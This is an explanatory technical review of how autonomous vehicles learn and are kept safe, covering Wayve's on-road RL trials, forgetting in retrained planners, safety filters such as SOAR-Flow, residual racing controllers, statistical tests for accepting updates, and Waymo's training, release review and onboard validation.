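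Their own system learns in the cloud. Cars upload data about traffic and road surfaces, servers update the driving policies in simulations of those conditions, and the cars download the updated policies. In simulations based on real traffic and pavement data, the system had 34% fewer potentially hazardous events than a standard RL algorithm. Learning in the car makes most sense when a change happens within hours and none of the policy's inputs reveal it, such as a heavy load in a van that doesn't measure its weight.

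### Trying out bad steering

Like the simulated lane-keeping car, the Twizy had to try out random variations in steering, but on a real road. During training, Wayve's software added a random deviation x to the network's output:

next x = x + θ(μ − x) + σε

Here ε is a fresh random number from a standard bell curve, μ is the level that x drifts back to, θ sets the speed of that drift, and σ sets the size of the new disturbance. In the simulator, θ was 0.6 and σ was 0.4. If μ is zero, each step keeps 40% of the old deviation and adds a new disturbance, which gives a typical deviation of 0.44 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. Kendall and colleagues adjusted the noise for the real car, noting that larger deviations let the algorithm try more, but small ones that fade quickly are easier for the safety driver to anticipate.

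Wayve's driving experiment gave direct evidence of this risk. The Twizy's training episodes were shorter on average than the 23 metres it covered between takeovers when it just drove straight. Xu and colleagues' simulated cars also crashed often when they trained without a safety filter. Developers can switch off the random deviations, but the policy then learns little about actions it wouldn't already choose.

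### Learning too much from a few trips

A car that learns in use gets its data from wherever it drives. After a month of motorway commuting, nearly all its recent experience is of motorways, and the updates fit the policy to them. Wayve's training procedure could give a few moments even more weight. It reused stored experience, but it most often chose the moments where the critic's predictions had been least accurate, and it gave new moments priority until each had been used at least once. Each round of updates drew 16,000 examples from a store that never held more than a few hundred metres of driving. If a shadow had fallen across the road during training, the policy could have learned to steer by it.

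The evidence for this in driving comes from imitation learning. Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019) reports that naive training on 30 hours of human driving produces a model that goes straight ahead at the average speed, because that is what most of the recordings contain. Wayve fixed this by balancing the manoeuvres in the training set. A team can do that when it has a large collection of recordings, but a car learning on the road has only the trips it has made so far.

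A more recent example, in *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), is much worse. The researchers took two planners that had learned from human driving and retrained them on seven groups of recorded scenes, one group after another. These updates were offline and used no reward, so they are evidence about updating driving networks in general, not about RL in particular. When the researchers trained only some small added layers in one of the planners, Diffusion Planner, a single group labelled "stationary" made it much worse on the other six. The average distance between its planned positions and the human driver's grew by about 8 metres on those groups.

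Cutting every group to 10,000 examples roughly halved the damage, so group size was only part of the problem. The researchers' training procedure may also have contributed, because it left out averaging the network's parameters over time.

### Overwriting old skills

New training can erase old skills because they share the same parameters. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and several have measured it in driving.

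Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a simulated car to park in spaces at four different angles, with 500,000 steps on each. They expected this to be easy because only the angle changed. The car learned to park in perpendicular spaces, but its success rate there dropped as soon as training moved on to diagonal ones, and the same happened after each later change. Adding elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, reduced the forgetting, but the car did not keep its earlier performance.

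Forgetting also affects larger driving models:

- *MindDrive* (2025) describes a model that combines vision and language and then trains by RL in a simulator. Two rounds of RL worked best. With more, its success rate fell from 55.1% to 45.1%, which the developers attribute to forgetting.
- In *H2C* (2025), a network that predicts where other vehicles will go had a 28.8% higher miss rate on its first task after learning later ones.
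- *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found severe forgetting when RL retuned a whole driving model. Its own method, which adds small modules, reduced the forgetting of individual cases by 41%.

Li, Mao and colleagues give the most useful figures for deployment because they compare each updated planner with the version it would replace. The table shows driving scores in simulation, from 0 to 1, after training on all seven groups in turn. "Replay" means the researchers mixed in 512 stored examples from each earlier group.

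| Planner | Before updates | All parameters retrained | Added layers only | Added layers with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 0.528 | 0.258 | 0.378 | 0.454 |
| Diffusion Planner | 0.823 | 0.538 | 0.318 | 0.828 |

Replay almost entirely protected Diffusion Planner here, though on a larger set of 630 scenarios it scored 0.820, compared with 0.851 before the updates.

Not all of this loss is forgetting. Averaged over 12 training runs, PlanTF's score on each group was already 0.13 below the original just after it had trained on that group, and it hardly changed afterwards. The updates therefore made the planner worse even on the group it had just trained on, which a method that only preserves old skills would not have prevented.

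### Learning from a false signal

Suppose the Twizy is driving well, with a value of 20, and the driver takes over to let a tractor pass. The algorithm records a value of 2 and learns to treat the steering just before as a mistake. Wayve's undo command exists for such cases, but it works only if a person notices the error before the next round of updates. A nervous driver who takes over too early would also affect what the car learns, and nobody would think to undo that.

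The reward itself may be wrong, as it was in most of the examples that Knox and colleagues examined. Kendall and colleagues warn that a car rewarded for the distance it drives without a takeover might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain. A reward can also stop working when the task changes. In the parking study, the reward that worked for perpendicular and diagonal spaces failed for parallel ones, and the researchers had to modify it. A car that learns in use may face such a task when no engineer is there to modify its reward.

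There is evidence from driving that errors in the reward cause problems, but the danger of learning from faulty sensors is still theoretical. For example, a car that measures its speed by counting wheel turns could collect extra reward for spinning its wheels on wet leaves. The racing car's missing LiDAR readings had no lasting effect on its networks because the networks were frozen. If they had been learning at the time, they could have picked up bad habits that persisted in a corridor without reflections.

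### Cars that stop being alike

If every car in a fleet learns from its own trips, cars that left the factory with identical software will start to behave differently. A thousand cars updating once a day would produce 365,000 versions of the software in a year. Testing one car is then weaker evidence of how the others will drive, and a company that finds a dangerous behavior in one car has to check them all.

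No study cited here has measured this in a real fleet, but Li, Mao and colleagues provide indirect evidence. When they trained Diffusion Planner's added layers on the seven groups in the original order, its final score was 0.318, compared with 0.776 when they reversed the order but kept the same starting point and data. Repeating the original order with different random numbers changed the score much less, to 0.364. Two cars could therefore meet the same situations in a different order and end up with very different abilities.

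The order of the tasks also mattered in the parking study. When Nolle and colleagues started training with parallel parking, the car failed to learn any of the four tasks.

### A new controller every few minutes

Each round of updates gave the Twizy a controller that nobody had tested. A round took the computer 25 seconds, whereas the proof for one of the racing-car networks took about 115 hours of computing. Even the newer tools could not recheck a camera-based policy after every update. A proof about a safety filter would still hold after each update, and restricted online adaptation limits what an update can do.

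Logically, a proof about an old network doesn't cover a new one, and the evidence from driving on how much an update changes in practice is discouraging. On average, an update to PlanTF changed the result from pass to fail or the reverse in 26–29% of the test scenarios outside the group it had just trained on. The overall pass rate fell by no more than 6 percentage points, so an assessor looking only at that figure would have missed most of the changes. Some of the changes were due to chance, since two training runs that differed only in their random numbers disagreed on between 4 and 13 of 56 scenarios.

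A bad update may also pass a quick test. Li, Mao and colleagues compared the planned trajectories with recorded human driving, which takes much less computation than simulating the drive. By this measure, 6 of the 12 final versions of PlanTF were better than the original, but in simulated driving all 12 scored lower than it.

*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) points out that each policy update can change which situations the car encounters, which can also make old tests less relevant.

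### Collecting data and retraining offline

By 2019 Wayve had replaced the Twizy with a fleet of Jaguars and switched to imitating recorded human driving, although it wrote that a robust policy would need to learn from both demonstrations and mistakes. Its published method now relies on a large model trained on recordings from its own and its partners' vehicles. *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) reports that 500 hours of American driving data brought the model close to its performance in Britain. Wayve also generates artificial video for training and testing away from the vehicle.

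In September 2026, Wayve and Uber began carrying passengers in London. Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reports that they had permission for 15 cars, each with a trained operator who can take over. Safety still depends partly on a human, as it did in the Twizy, but the operator supervises a model that has already learned to drive.

Other companies also collect data from their fleets and retrain offline. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how Tesla gathers data on unusual situations from its cars, retrains its network frequently and sends the new version to the whole fleet. Offline training can include more than imitation. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that copying expert drivers is not enough for reliable driving, partly because small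 errors accumulate, and survey ways to train the model further. Developers can use RL for this in a simulator, so that crashes during training don't injure anyone.

Retraining offline also lets a team balance the data, remove faulty recordings and give every car the same tested version. However, a known fault stays in every car until the next release.

Retraining offline doesn't guarantee that the new version is better. Li, Mao and colleagues made all their updates offline, and none of the 24 training runs in their main experiment measurably improved simulated driving. PlanTF scored 0.480 after training on all seven groups together and 0.258 after training on them in turn, both below its original 0.528. The main test used only 56 scenarios and could have missed a small improvement. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* also warns that adding data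 can make a policy worse, and argues for this reason against relying on retraining alone. But a team that retrains offline can test the new version and keep the old one if it is better, whereas a car that learns on the road may already be driving with the worse policy when someone discovers the problem.

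## Restricted online adaptation on a ground vehicle

In restricted online adaptation, a controller learns while the vehicle is in use, but engineers limit which parts of the controller may change, which actions the vehicle may carry out, or when an update takes effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, tested such a system, SOAR-Flow, on an uncrewed ground vehicle. While its policy continues to learn, a safety filter checks every action before the vehicle executes it.

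### How the loop works

SOAR-Flow's policy outputs a target point, and a conventional MPC tracker works out the steering and acceleration needed to reach it. In the simulated version, the point lies up to 10 metres ahead and up to 3.7 metres to either side.

The policy first learns by imitation. It is a *flow* network, which starts from a random point and moves it in small steps towards an action like those in the demonstrations. This helps when several different actions would work. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that averages them will aim at the obstacle. A flow network can pass on either side, depending on its starting point.

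During online learning, each step goes as follows:

1. The policy proposes a target.
2. The filter predicts how the tracker would drive towards it. It checks that the predicted path satisfies a set of CBF conditions and ends in a state where a backup controller could keep the vehicle safe.
3. If the path fails the check, the filter looks for another target that passes, such as one that leads round the obstacle.
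4. The vehicle carries out the first command of the approved path.
5. The program stores the proposed target, the executed target, whether the filter had to make a correction, and what happened next.

### Learning from corrections

When the filter changes the target the policy proposed, the reward measures only the executed target, so the critic learns the value of that target. Otherwise, the policy could be rewarded for aiming at an obstacle because the filter steered around it.

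The critic can also overrate actions it has very little data on. A common remedy is to lower its estimates for such actions during training, but lowering them too far makes the critic undervalue things the policy already does well, and later updates may then undo them. An existing method, Cal-QL, pushes each estimate Q down only while Q is above b, the total reward the vehicle actually collected from that point on.

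SOAR-Flow makes this change gradual, which Li and colleagues call value calibration. Its critic predicts how much the total reward varies, σ, as well as its average. The pressure on an estimate is proportional to

Φ((Q − b) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. As an invented example, let b be 100 and σ be 10. An estimate of 120 gets 98% of the full pressure, an estimate of 100 gets half, and an estimate of 80 gets 2%.

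The filter's corrections serve as training examples. Whenever the filter changes a target, the policy learns to produce the corrected target from the same situation and the same random starting point.

Another network predicts how much the filter will have to correct the policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, with sooner corrections counting for more. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, corrections at every future step score 1, while a single correction ten steps ahead scores about 0.035. Training penalises the policy for high predictions, so a vehicle heading too fast for a narrow gap can learn to slow down before the filter has to act.

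The filter's MPC plans only a short way ahead, so a policy that always copied the filter could never become much better than it. SOAR-Flow therefore reduces the weight of the corrections and the penalty as the predicted need for correction falls. The filter's safety limits stay the same. Li and colleagues prove that this guidance disappears if the predicted need falls to zero, but they only assume that it does.

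### Catching up with a controller that doesn't learn

The simulations used MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates different road layouts. An MPC controller supplied demonstrations on ten layouts. The policy then learned online for a million steps on twenty others, in five separate training runs.

The learned policies' returns and success rates in the table come from tests with the filter's corrections switched off, although the MPC tracker still steered the vehicle. A drive counts as a success if the vehicle arrives without a collision, a road departure or any other safety cost. The last column shows how often the filter intervened when it was on.

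| Controller | Return | Success | Steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed CBF-MPC controller, no learning | 350.0 | 100% | – |
| Imitation only | 309.1 | 70% | 3.3% |
| Online learning without the protective terms | 278.2 | 42% | 37.1% |
| SOAR-Flow without learning from corrections | 335.8 | 86% | 5.0% |
| SOAR-Flow without value calibration | 338.0 | 92% | 2.5% |
| SOAR-Flow without the correction predictor | 341.6 | 92% | 2.0% |
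| SOAR-Flow | 352.3 | 100% | 0.7% |

The third row shows that a filter can protect the vehicle while the policy gets worse. Without calibration, corrective examples or the predictor, the policy was worse after a million steps of online learning than the imitator it started from, and the filter corrected more than a third of its actions. Each of the three additions helped, and the corrective examples helped most.

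However, the fixed controller already scored 350.0 without learning. SOAR-Flow gained 43 points online, but 41 of them only brought it up to that level. The remaining 2.3 points are about equal to the typical difference between training runs (2.1). An engineer who wants to use SOAR-Flow has to build a CBF-MPC filter first, and in this simulation a controller of that kind drove practically as well by itself. The twenty layouts were also the ones the policy had practised on.

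### Twenty trials per task

The vehicle tests are more favourable to learning. A human driver recorded 24 demonstrations of passing an obstacle, half on each side. The vehicle then learned online on two tasks in turn. In one, an obstruction blocked one of the two demonstrated routes. The other was a figure of eight around two obstacles, where the vehicle had to prepare for the second turn as it finished the first. Li and colleagues also tested the final policy, with its parameters frozen, on a new course, a right-angled bend with two obstacles.

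They trained the policy three times from different random starts and ran 20 trials of each method on each task, again without letting the filter correct the learned policies. Gaussian-DSAC is another RL method they used for comparison.

| Controller | Blocked route | Figure of eight | New bend | Time, figure of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed CBF-MPC controller | 100% | 95% | 85% | 16.72 s |
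| Imitation only | 85% | 65% | 55% | 18.21 s |
| Gaussian-DSAC | 95% | 90% | 90% | 15.96 s |
| SOAR-Flow | 100% | 100% | 95% | 15.36 s |

Twenty trials are too few to measure reliability. The 95% success rate on the new bend represents 19 successes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 99.9%. The fixed controller had 17 successes, with an interval from 62% to 97%, so the two intervals overlap widely. If chance alone had divided the four failures between these two controllers, their failure counts would have differed by two or more about 60% of the time.

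The times are better evidence, because SOAR-Flow completed the figure of eight 1.36 seconds (about 8%) faster than the fixed controller, and each controller's times varied by only about 0.3 seconds. SOAR-Flow's average minimum clearance from the obstacles was also slightly larger, at 80 cm compared with 78 cm. Li and colleagues don't report whether retuning the fixed controller would have achieved the same.

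### What the safety bound guarantees

Li and colleagues prove a lower limit on the safety margin h while the policy learns. The filter requires the vehicle to keep at least a share ρ of its margin at every step. If errors in the vehicle model can reduce the real margin by up to ε more than that per step, then after t steps

hₜ ≥ ρᵗh₀ − ε(1 − ρᵗ) / (1 − ρ)

With a perfect model, ε is zero and a margin that starts positive never becomes negative. Suppose instead that ρ is 0.9, ε is 0.02 and the margin starts at 1. The guaranteed margin is 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88 after one step and 0.22 after ten. It is negative from the eighteenth step onwards and approaches −0.02 / (1 − 0.9) = −0.2.

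If h is the clearance in metres beyond a required minimum, the vehicle may come up to 20 cm closer than that minimum. A designer who knows that ε is 0.02 can add 20 cm to the requirement. But if the tyres lose grip and ε rises to 0.1, the possible shortfall grows to 1 metre. As with other filters, the guarantee holds after every update to the policy, but its reliability depends on how accurately the model's error is estimated.

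The proof also assumes that the filter can always find an approved path. The backup controller ensures this for the vehicle in the model, but a real vehicle that drifts off the predicted path may reach a state from which the filter cannot find an approved path. The bound covers only the moments when the filter checks the vehicle's path, not the movement between checks.

There is evidence that these assumptions don't always hold. In one trial on the new bend, the fixed CBF-MPC controller hit the second obstacle. Li and colleagues say this shows the need to keep enough clearance for the next obstacle. Even in simulation, SOAR-Flow's safety cost during filtered training was small but not zero.

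### A supervisor for a small racing car

In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) trained a one-tenth-scale racing car from scratch, whereas SOAR-Flow began with a policy that could already drive. The car drove at a constant 2 m/s on a mapped track with no other vehicles, and the policy controlled only the steering angle. A program called a supervisor replaced the safety driver that Wayve had used.

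Before training, the researchers computed which states are safe. They divided the track into 2.5 cm squares and the car's heading into 41 directions, and at first marked every state on the track as safe. They then kept removing states from which none of nine steering angles led to another safe state, until there were none left to remove. The state of a car pointing straight at a nearby wall, for example, is removed early. From every remaining state, at least one steering angle keeps the car within the safe states, which is the recursive feasibility that simple filters lack.

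While the car is driving, the supervisor predicts where the proposed steering angle would take it in the next tenth of a second and looks up that state in the table of safe states. If the state is unsafe, a simple controller steers towards the centre line instead. The table guarantees that some safe angle exists, but Evans and colleagues don't describe any check that the simple controller's angle is safe.

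The reward is −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise. Each intervention also ends the training episode, because the car then does something the policy didn't choose. SOAR-Flow gets more information from each correction, because its policy also learns which action would have been acceptable.

After two laps, or about 800 steps, the car rarely needed the supervisor. This took ten minutes, including stops every 20 steps to update the network. The trained policy then drove a lap of the real track without the supervisor in 32.5 seconds, compared with 35.5 seconds for a policy trained for 30,000 steps in simulation. It also steered much more smoothly.

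The supervisor protected the car during training but didn't make the resulting policy safe. In separate simulations on a harder track, policies trained this way completed 95% of their test laps without the supervisor and crashed in the rest. The safe states also assume a constant low speed and no sideways slip. Letting the car choose its own speed would add a dimension to the table, and accounting for other moving vehicles would add several more.

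### Adapting only the vehicle model

A more cautious option is to keep the driving policy fixed and let the vehicle update only its estimates of a few physical quantities. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes MPC controllers that continuously estimate the vehicle's mass or the grip of its tyres. The estimator compares the predicted motion with the measured motion and adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference. The controller's goals and constraints stay as the engineers wrote them.

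An assessor can examine this kind of adaptation in advance. If only a friction coefficient between 0.1 and 1 can change, a test programme can cover the whole range, whereas nobody can test every set of values for thousands of network weights.

A single wrong estimate can still cause a crash. A car braking from 20 m/s needs about 25 metres to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.8, but 68 metres if it is 0.3. If the estimate stays at 0.8 when the car reaches a wet surface, the controller would brake far too late.

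Two recent designs limit what the estimator may learn. The controller in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) uses a tyre model that is accurate only while the tyres are below their grip limit. Learning from data recorded at the limit can produce incorrect estimates, so a monitor controls which data the estimator may use. The racing controller in *AD-MPCC* (2026) chooses the tyre parameters that minimise the sum of two penalties, one for errors in predicting the car's recent motion, with the latest data counting most, and one for moving away from the values measured on the normal track surface. The second penalty prevents a few odd readings from changing the model much.

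Learned models can work in a similar way. In *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (2025), a vehicle model adds up the outputs of several trained networks, each multiplied by a coefficient. On new terrain, only the coefficients change, and the model adapts within seconds. The driving agent in *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) started with incorrect vehicle parameters and updated them after every ten episodes, which brought them closer to the true values.

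A better model can improve performance considerably. *Learning Based MPC for Autonomous Driving Using a Low Dimensional Residual Model* (2024) reports a simulated test on a 2.3 km race track. After each lap, the program updated a small learned model of the difference between the motion predicted by the physical equations and the car's actual motion. The lap time fell from 119.63 to 104.85 seconds after five laps, although the MPC controller never changed.

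The advantage comes from the parameters having a known meaning and range, as well as from their small number. In experiments by Li, Mao and colleagues, updating only Diffusion Planner's added layers, which had 0.6% as many parameters as the network, could do more damage than retraining the whole network.

### Limiting the size of the correction

In *residual* learning, a conventional controller does the driving and the learned policy adds a correction to its commands. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual form:

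action = base action + ω × learned correction

where ω scales the correction. With a correction of zero, the car drives exactly as the engineers designed it to.

In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025), Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues trained such a policy entirely on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The base controller could steer up to 0.42 radians (24 degrees) either way. The policy could change that steering angle by at most 0.15 radians (9 degrees), and could lower the target speed by up to 0.5 m/s or raise it by up to 2 m/s. Training took one battery charge, or 20 to 33 minutes.

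With the best base controller, the policy reduced the average lap time from 10.50 to 9.56 seconds. A policy without a base controller also beat that controller, but only after 82 minutes of driving.

The base controller completed 20 laps on each track without leaving it. With the learned correction, the car crossed the boundary several times despite the limits on the correction, mostly by cutting corners slightly. When three trained policies ran on a different track without further training, two became so unstable that the researchers had to stop the test.

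A small correction can have a large effect near the limit of grip. The force needed to hold a corner rises with the square of the speed, so taking it at 6 m/s instead of 4 m/s requires 2.25 times as much grip. Hildisch and colleagues already used a simple filter, which returned control to the base controller when the car's heading differed too much from the planned line's. They suggest adding a filter that uses a vehicle model to reduce the boundary violations.

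### Letting a trained teacher take over

SOAR-Flow and the racing-car supervisor check actions against an explicit model of the vehicle. Where no such model is available, another trained policy can intervene. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, tested this on simulated motorway lane changes. A teacher policy trained in a simpler setting takes over when the student policy's safety cost, based on the time gap to nearby vehicles, exceeds a threshold. The threshold changes with the student's recent record, so the teacher intervenes less as the student becomes safer.

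The method reduced the crash rate by 75% compared with a standard algorithm that limits average risk, and raised the average speed by 7%. Huang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher's advice may not suit the new traffic. Unlike a filter with a proof, a teacher can therefore be wrong when it takes over.

### Holding updates until they pass a test

The remaining option is to keep the old policy in use until a newly learned one has proved better. The planner by Hu and colleagues works like this, and DCARL similarly requires evidence before its learned policy replaces the rules. Hu and colleagues compared confidence levels of 70%, 80% and 90%. At higher levels, the planner accepted fewer updates, but its performance rose more steadily.

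The result depends on where the test data come from. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly retrain a policy and keep the new version if an evaluator scores it higher than the old one. The evaluator is usually a critic trained on the same data as the policy. The paper adds a second evaluator whose test scenes the training program could neither access nor influence.

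The driving experiments used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories from 0 to 1 on recorded scenes. The policies trained on data from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the hidden scenes came from Boston. In one set of runs, the retrained policies gained about 0.05 points on the scenes used inside the training loop but lost between 0.075 and 0.107 in Boston. More accurate scoring would not have solved the problem, because even with the true scores on its own scenes, the loop would have accepted 8 of 15 updates that made the driving worse in Boston. Most of the loss also appeared on unseen recordings from the training cities, so it wasn't just due to the move to a new city.

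Their own test runs the old and new policies on the same hidden scenes and subtracts the old policy's score from the new one's. After each recorded drive, it calculates an interval for the average difference. It accepts the update once the whole interval is above zero and rejects it once the whole interval is below. If neither happens before the data run out, the old policy stays. The calculation accounts for repeated checking, so the chance of accepting a worse policy is at most 5% per update, provided the scenes are a fair sample.

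The researchers tried the test on 76 pairs of policies whose true difference they knew. It accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 deteriorations. In a training loop that did produce improvements, the score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 when decisions were based on this test, but only to 0.649 when they were based on the loop's own critic.

The 5% limit applies to each update, so a car that updated daily could make up to 18 wrong decisions a year on average and stay within it. The test also needs a lot of data. In the main driving runs, it used about 355,000 scene evaluations to decide on 45 updates, though this was less than half the number needed to score every scene each time.

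Physical tests are harder still. Huang, Wan and colleagues compared two versions of a published driving model on a full-size electric van, one trained by imitation and the other improved further by RL in simulation. In six pairs of drives on a 144-metre route, a safety driver stopped both versions in the same left-hand bend every time. The RL version got further in all six pairs, by 10 metres on average. This is fairly good evidence that it was better, but the sequential test, which also estimates the size of the improvement, was still inconclusive after the twelve drives. By contrast, the racing car that Hildisch and colleagues trained switched to a newer version of its policy every second.

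## Waymo: training in simulation, fixed releases and an onboard check

Most of the controllers described so far have run only in a simulator or on a single test vehicle. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, uses RL to train driverless cars that carry the public. Waymo reports that its cars had covered more than 270 million miles (about 435 million km) without a driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026.

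Waymo describes the system in two posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). Both explain the design but give no measurements of how well the individual parts work.

### From sensors to a trajectory

Waymo built the system around a large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model. Its *sensor fusion encoder* combines camera, LiDAR and radar readings over time and outputs the objects around the car, along with *embeddings*, which are learned lists of numbers like the latent state in Chen and colleagues' controller.

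A slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets camera images of unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead, and the model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route even if the lane is clear. A *world decoder* uses the output of both models to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's trajectory.

Waymo can train its whole network at once from errors in the trajectory, as in an end-to-end system that goes straight from pixels to steering. But its network also outputs a structured description of the objects in the scene, their attributes and the road layout. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios notes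 that a demanding standard also suits Waymo commercially, because it has a long head start on its rivals.

Like Chen and colleagues' decoded map, the structured description can show whether the car detected a pedestrian before a near miss, but not whether the detection made the car brake. The trajectory also depends on the embeddings, which nobody can read.

The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains large teacher models and distils them into smaller student models. The students are still neural networks, unlike VIPER's decision trees, so they run faster than their teachers but are no easier to interpret.

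### Learning in the simulator and from the fleet

Waymo trains its driving system, the Waymo Driver, in two loops. Both rely on a model called the Critic, which looks for bad driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. (This is not the critic of actor-critic training.)

The inner loop is reinforcement learning in a simulator. The structured description helps score the driving because a program can use the objects' positions to check whether the car hit something.

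The simulated road users react to the car, unlike recorded traffic. If the car cuts in front of a van in a recording, the van carries on as if the car weren't there. The quality of the training depends on how realistic the reactions are. If simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, for example, the Driver may learn to force its way into traffic.

The outer loop starts with real driving. The Critic searches the fleet's logs for mistakes, and Waymo generates a better alternative for each one and adds it to the training data. The company then retrains the Driver, tests it in the simulator, uses the Critic to verify the fixes, and releases the new version only after a safety review. On this description, a car that makes a mistake keeps driving with a frozen policy until the next release, whereas Wayve's Twizy learned on the spot.

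The Driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so they may share its weaknesses. If that model is poor at recognising closed lanes, the simulator might rarely produce them and the Critic might not detect when the Driver enters one. Waymo writes that without a good Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". It also uses feedback from riders and local communities, which doesn't depend on the model. But the experiments in *Keep or Roll Back?* showed how easily a training loop can accept harmful updates when it scores them on its own scenes.

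NVIDIA (2026) describes similar stages for Halos, its safety system for autonomous vehicles, with one computer for training, another for simulation and a third in the car. NVIDIA supplies the hardware, software and models, whereas Waymo owns and runs its fleet. A manufacturer that uses Halos would therefore still need evidence about its own cars, since their sensors, policy and routes may differ from those of other manufacturers' cars.

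### Who approves a release

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes the review. The company applies twelve acceptance criteria before any major change, which can be a safety-relevant software update, a new service area or a new vehicle. The criteria cover whether the Driver meets its stated requirements, performs well where it will operate, and keeps known risks under control, and whether Waymo has monitoring to catch new ones. A steering committee and a Safety Board oversee the decision.

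They apply the standard of "absence of unreasonable risk", and the results feed into a safety case. In *Building a credible case for safety*, Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe a safety case for driverless operation as a formal explanation of how a company determines that its system is safe enough, with supporting evidence. Waymo writes that the industry has no consensus on how to build one.

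Every car that receives a release has the same frozen policy, so this process avoids several dangers of online learning. However, Waymo itself chose the criteria, collects the evidence and makes the release decision. It mentions targets for the remaining risk in its post but doesn't give their values.

### A learned check on a learned driver

Once a version is on the road, the last safeguard is an onboard validation layer that checks every trajectory the Driver proposes. In December 2025 Waymo called this layer "separate and rigorous". In the August 2026 post it went further, calling the layer independent and "a hard backstop" for any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

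The layer is "AI-based", according to the same passage. Waymo says it checks plans against physical constraints and traffic laws, using techniques that include RL and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". It is therefore quite different from the filters described earlier, whose guarantees came from a short calculation that engineers could verify.

It makes sense to use learning in such a check because a fixed rule against crossing a solid line would trap the car behind a broken-down lorry, and no simple formula can interpret a police officer's hand signals. Chow and colleagues raised the same difficulty with their snow example.

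How much this weakens the guarantee depends on what the learned part does, which Waymo doesn't explain. It might only help to find a safe alternative after fixed equations have rejected a trajectory. In that case the equations still determine what the car may do, and would reject a bad suggestion too. But if a network estimates whether a trajectory will end in a collision, or determines whether a traffic law applies, a mistake can let a dangerous trajectory through, as happened with the learned filter in Oh and colleagues' experiments.

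Independence also depends on whether the Driver and the check make the same mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the Driver proposes a dangerous trajectory once every 10,000 miles and the check misses one in a hundred of these. If the failures are unrelated, a dangerous trajectory gets through once every million miles. Now suppose that a tenth of the dangerous proposals come from a perception error that also makes the check miss them, and that the check still misses one in a hundred of the rest. A dangerous trajectory then gets through about every 92,000 miles, or 11 times as often.

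Waymo's December post suggests that the planner and the onboard check share some information. The world decoder, which generates the trajectory, also produces "signals for trajectory validation", and Waymo lists safety validation in the car as a use for the structured scene description. So if the encoder misses a row of cones, the cones could be missing from both the plan and the check. A layer that also examined raw LiDAR data might still catch the error, but Waymo does not say in either post whether its layer does this.

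Neither post gives the reward function, the share of training that uses RL, or the Critic's error rate. Waymo also doesn't state how often the validation layer intervenes, how many dangerous trajectories it misses, what the car does after a rejection, or whether anyone has formally verified any part of the layer. "Hard backstop" therefore describes the layer's purpose, and there are no public figures for how well it works.

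### How many miles are enough

Without a proof, the main public evidence is the driving record. The simplest calculation concerns events that haven't happened yet. If crashes of some kind occur at random at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

This equals 5% when rn is about 3. If the rate were above 3/n, the chance of driving n miles without such a crash would be less than 5%. A rate that high is therefore hard to believe after n miles without one. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

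In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to road deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an autonomous fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 / 100 million), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. To show that its rate is at most half the human rate, it would have to drive about 550 million miles without a death.

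Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but the calculation holds only for a fleet with no deaths. With one death, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the fleet needs 435 million miles. Waymo's headline figures count deaths together with serious injuries, so they don't show how many deaths there were.

Less severe crashes are common enough to measure directly. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction in crashes compared with human drivers and the number of crashes avoided. Dividing the number avoided by the percentage reduction gives the approximate totals.

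| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 185 | 1,026 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 78 | 435 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The figures include crashes that other drivers caused. They are strong evidence that the fleet as a whole has far fewer injury crashes than average drivers. If the human benchmark is right, the reduction in injury crashes is between about 79% and 85%, allowing for chance. The range for serious-injury crashes is wider, at 85% to 99%, because there were only about three.

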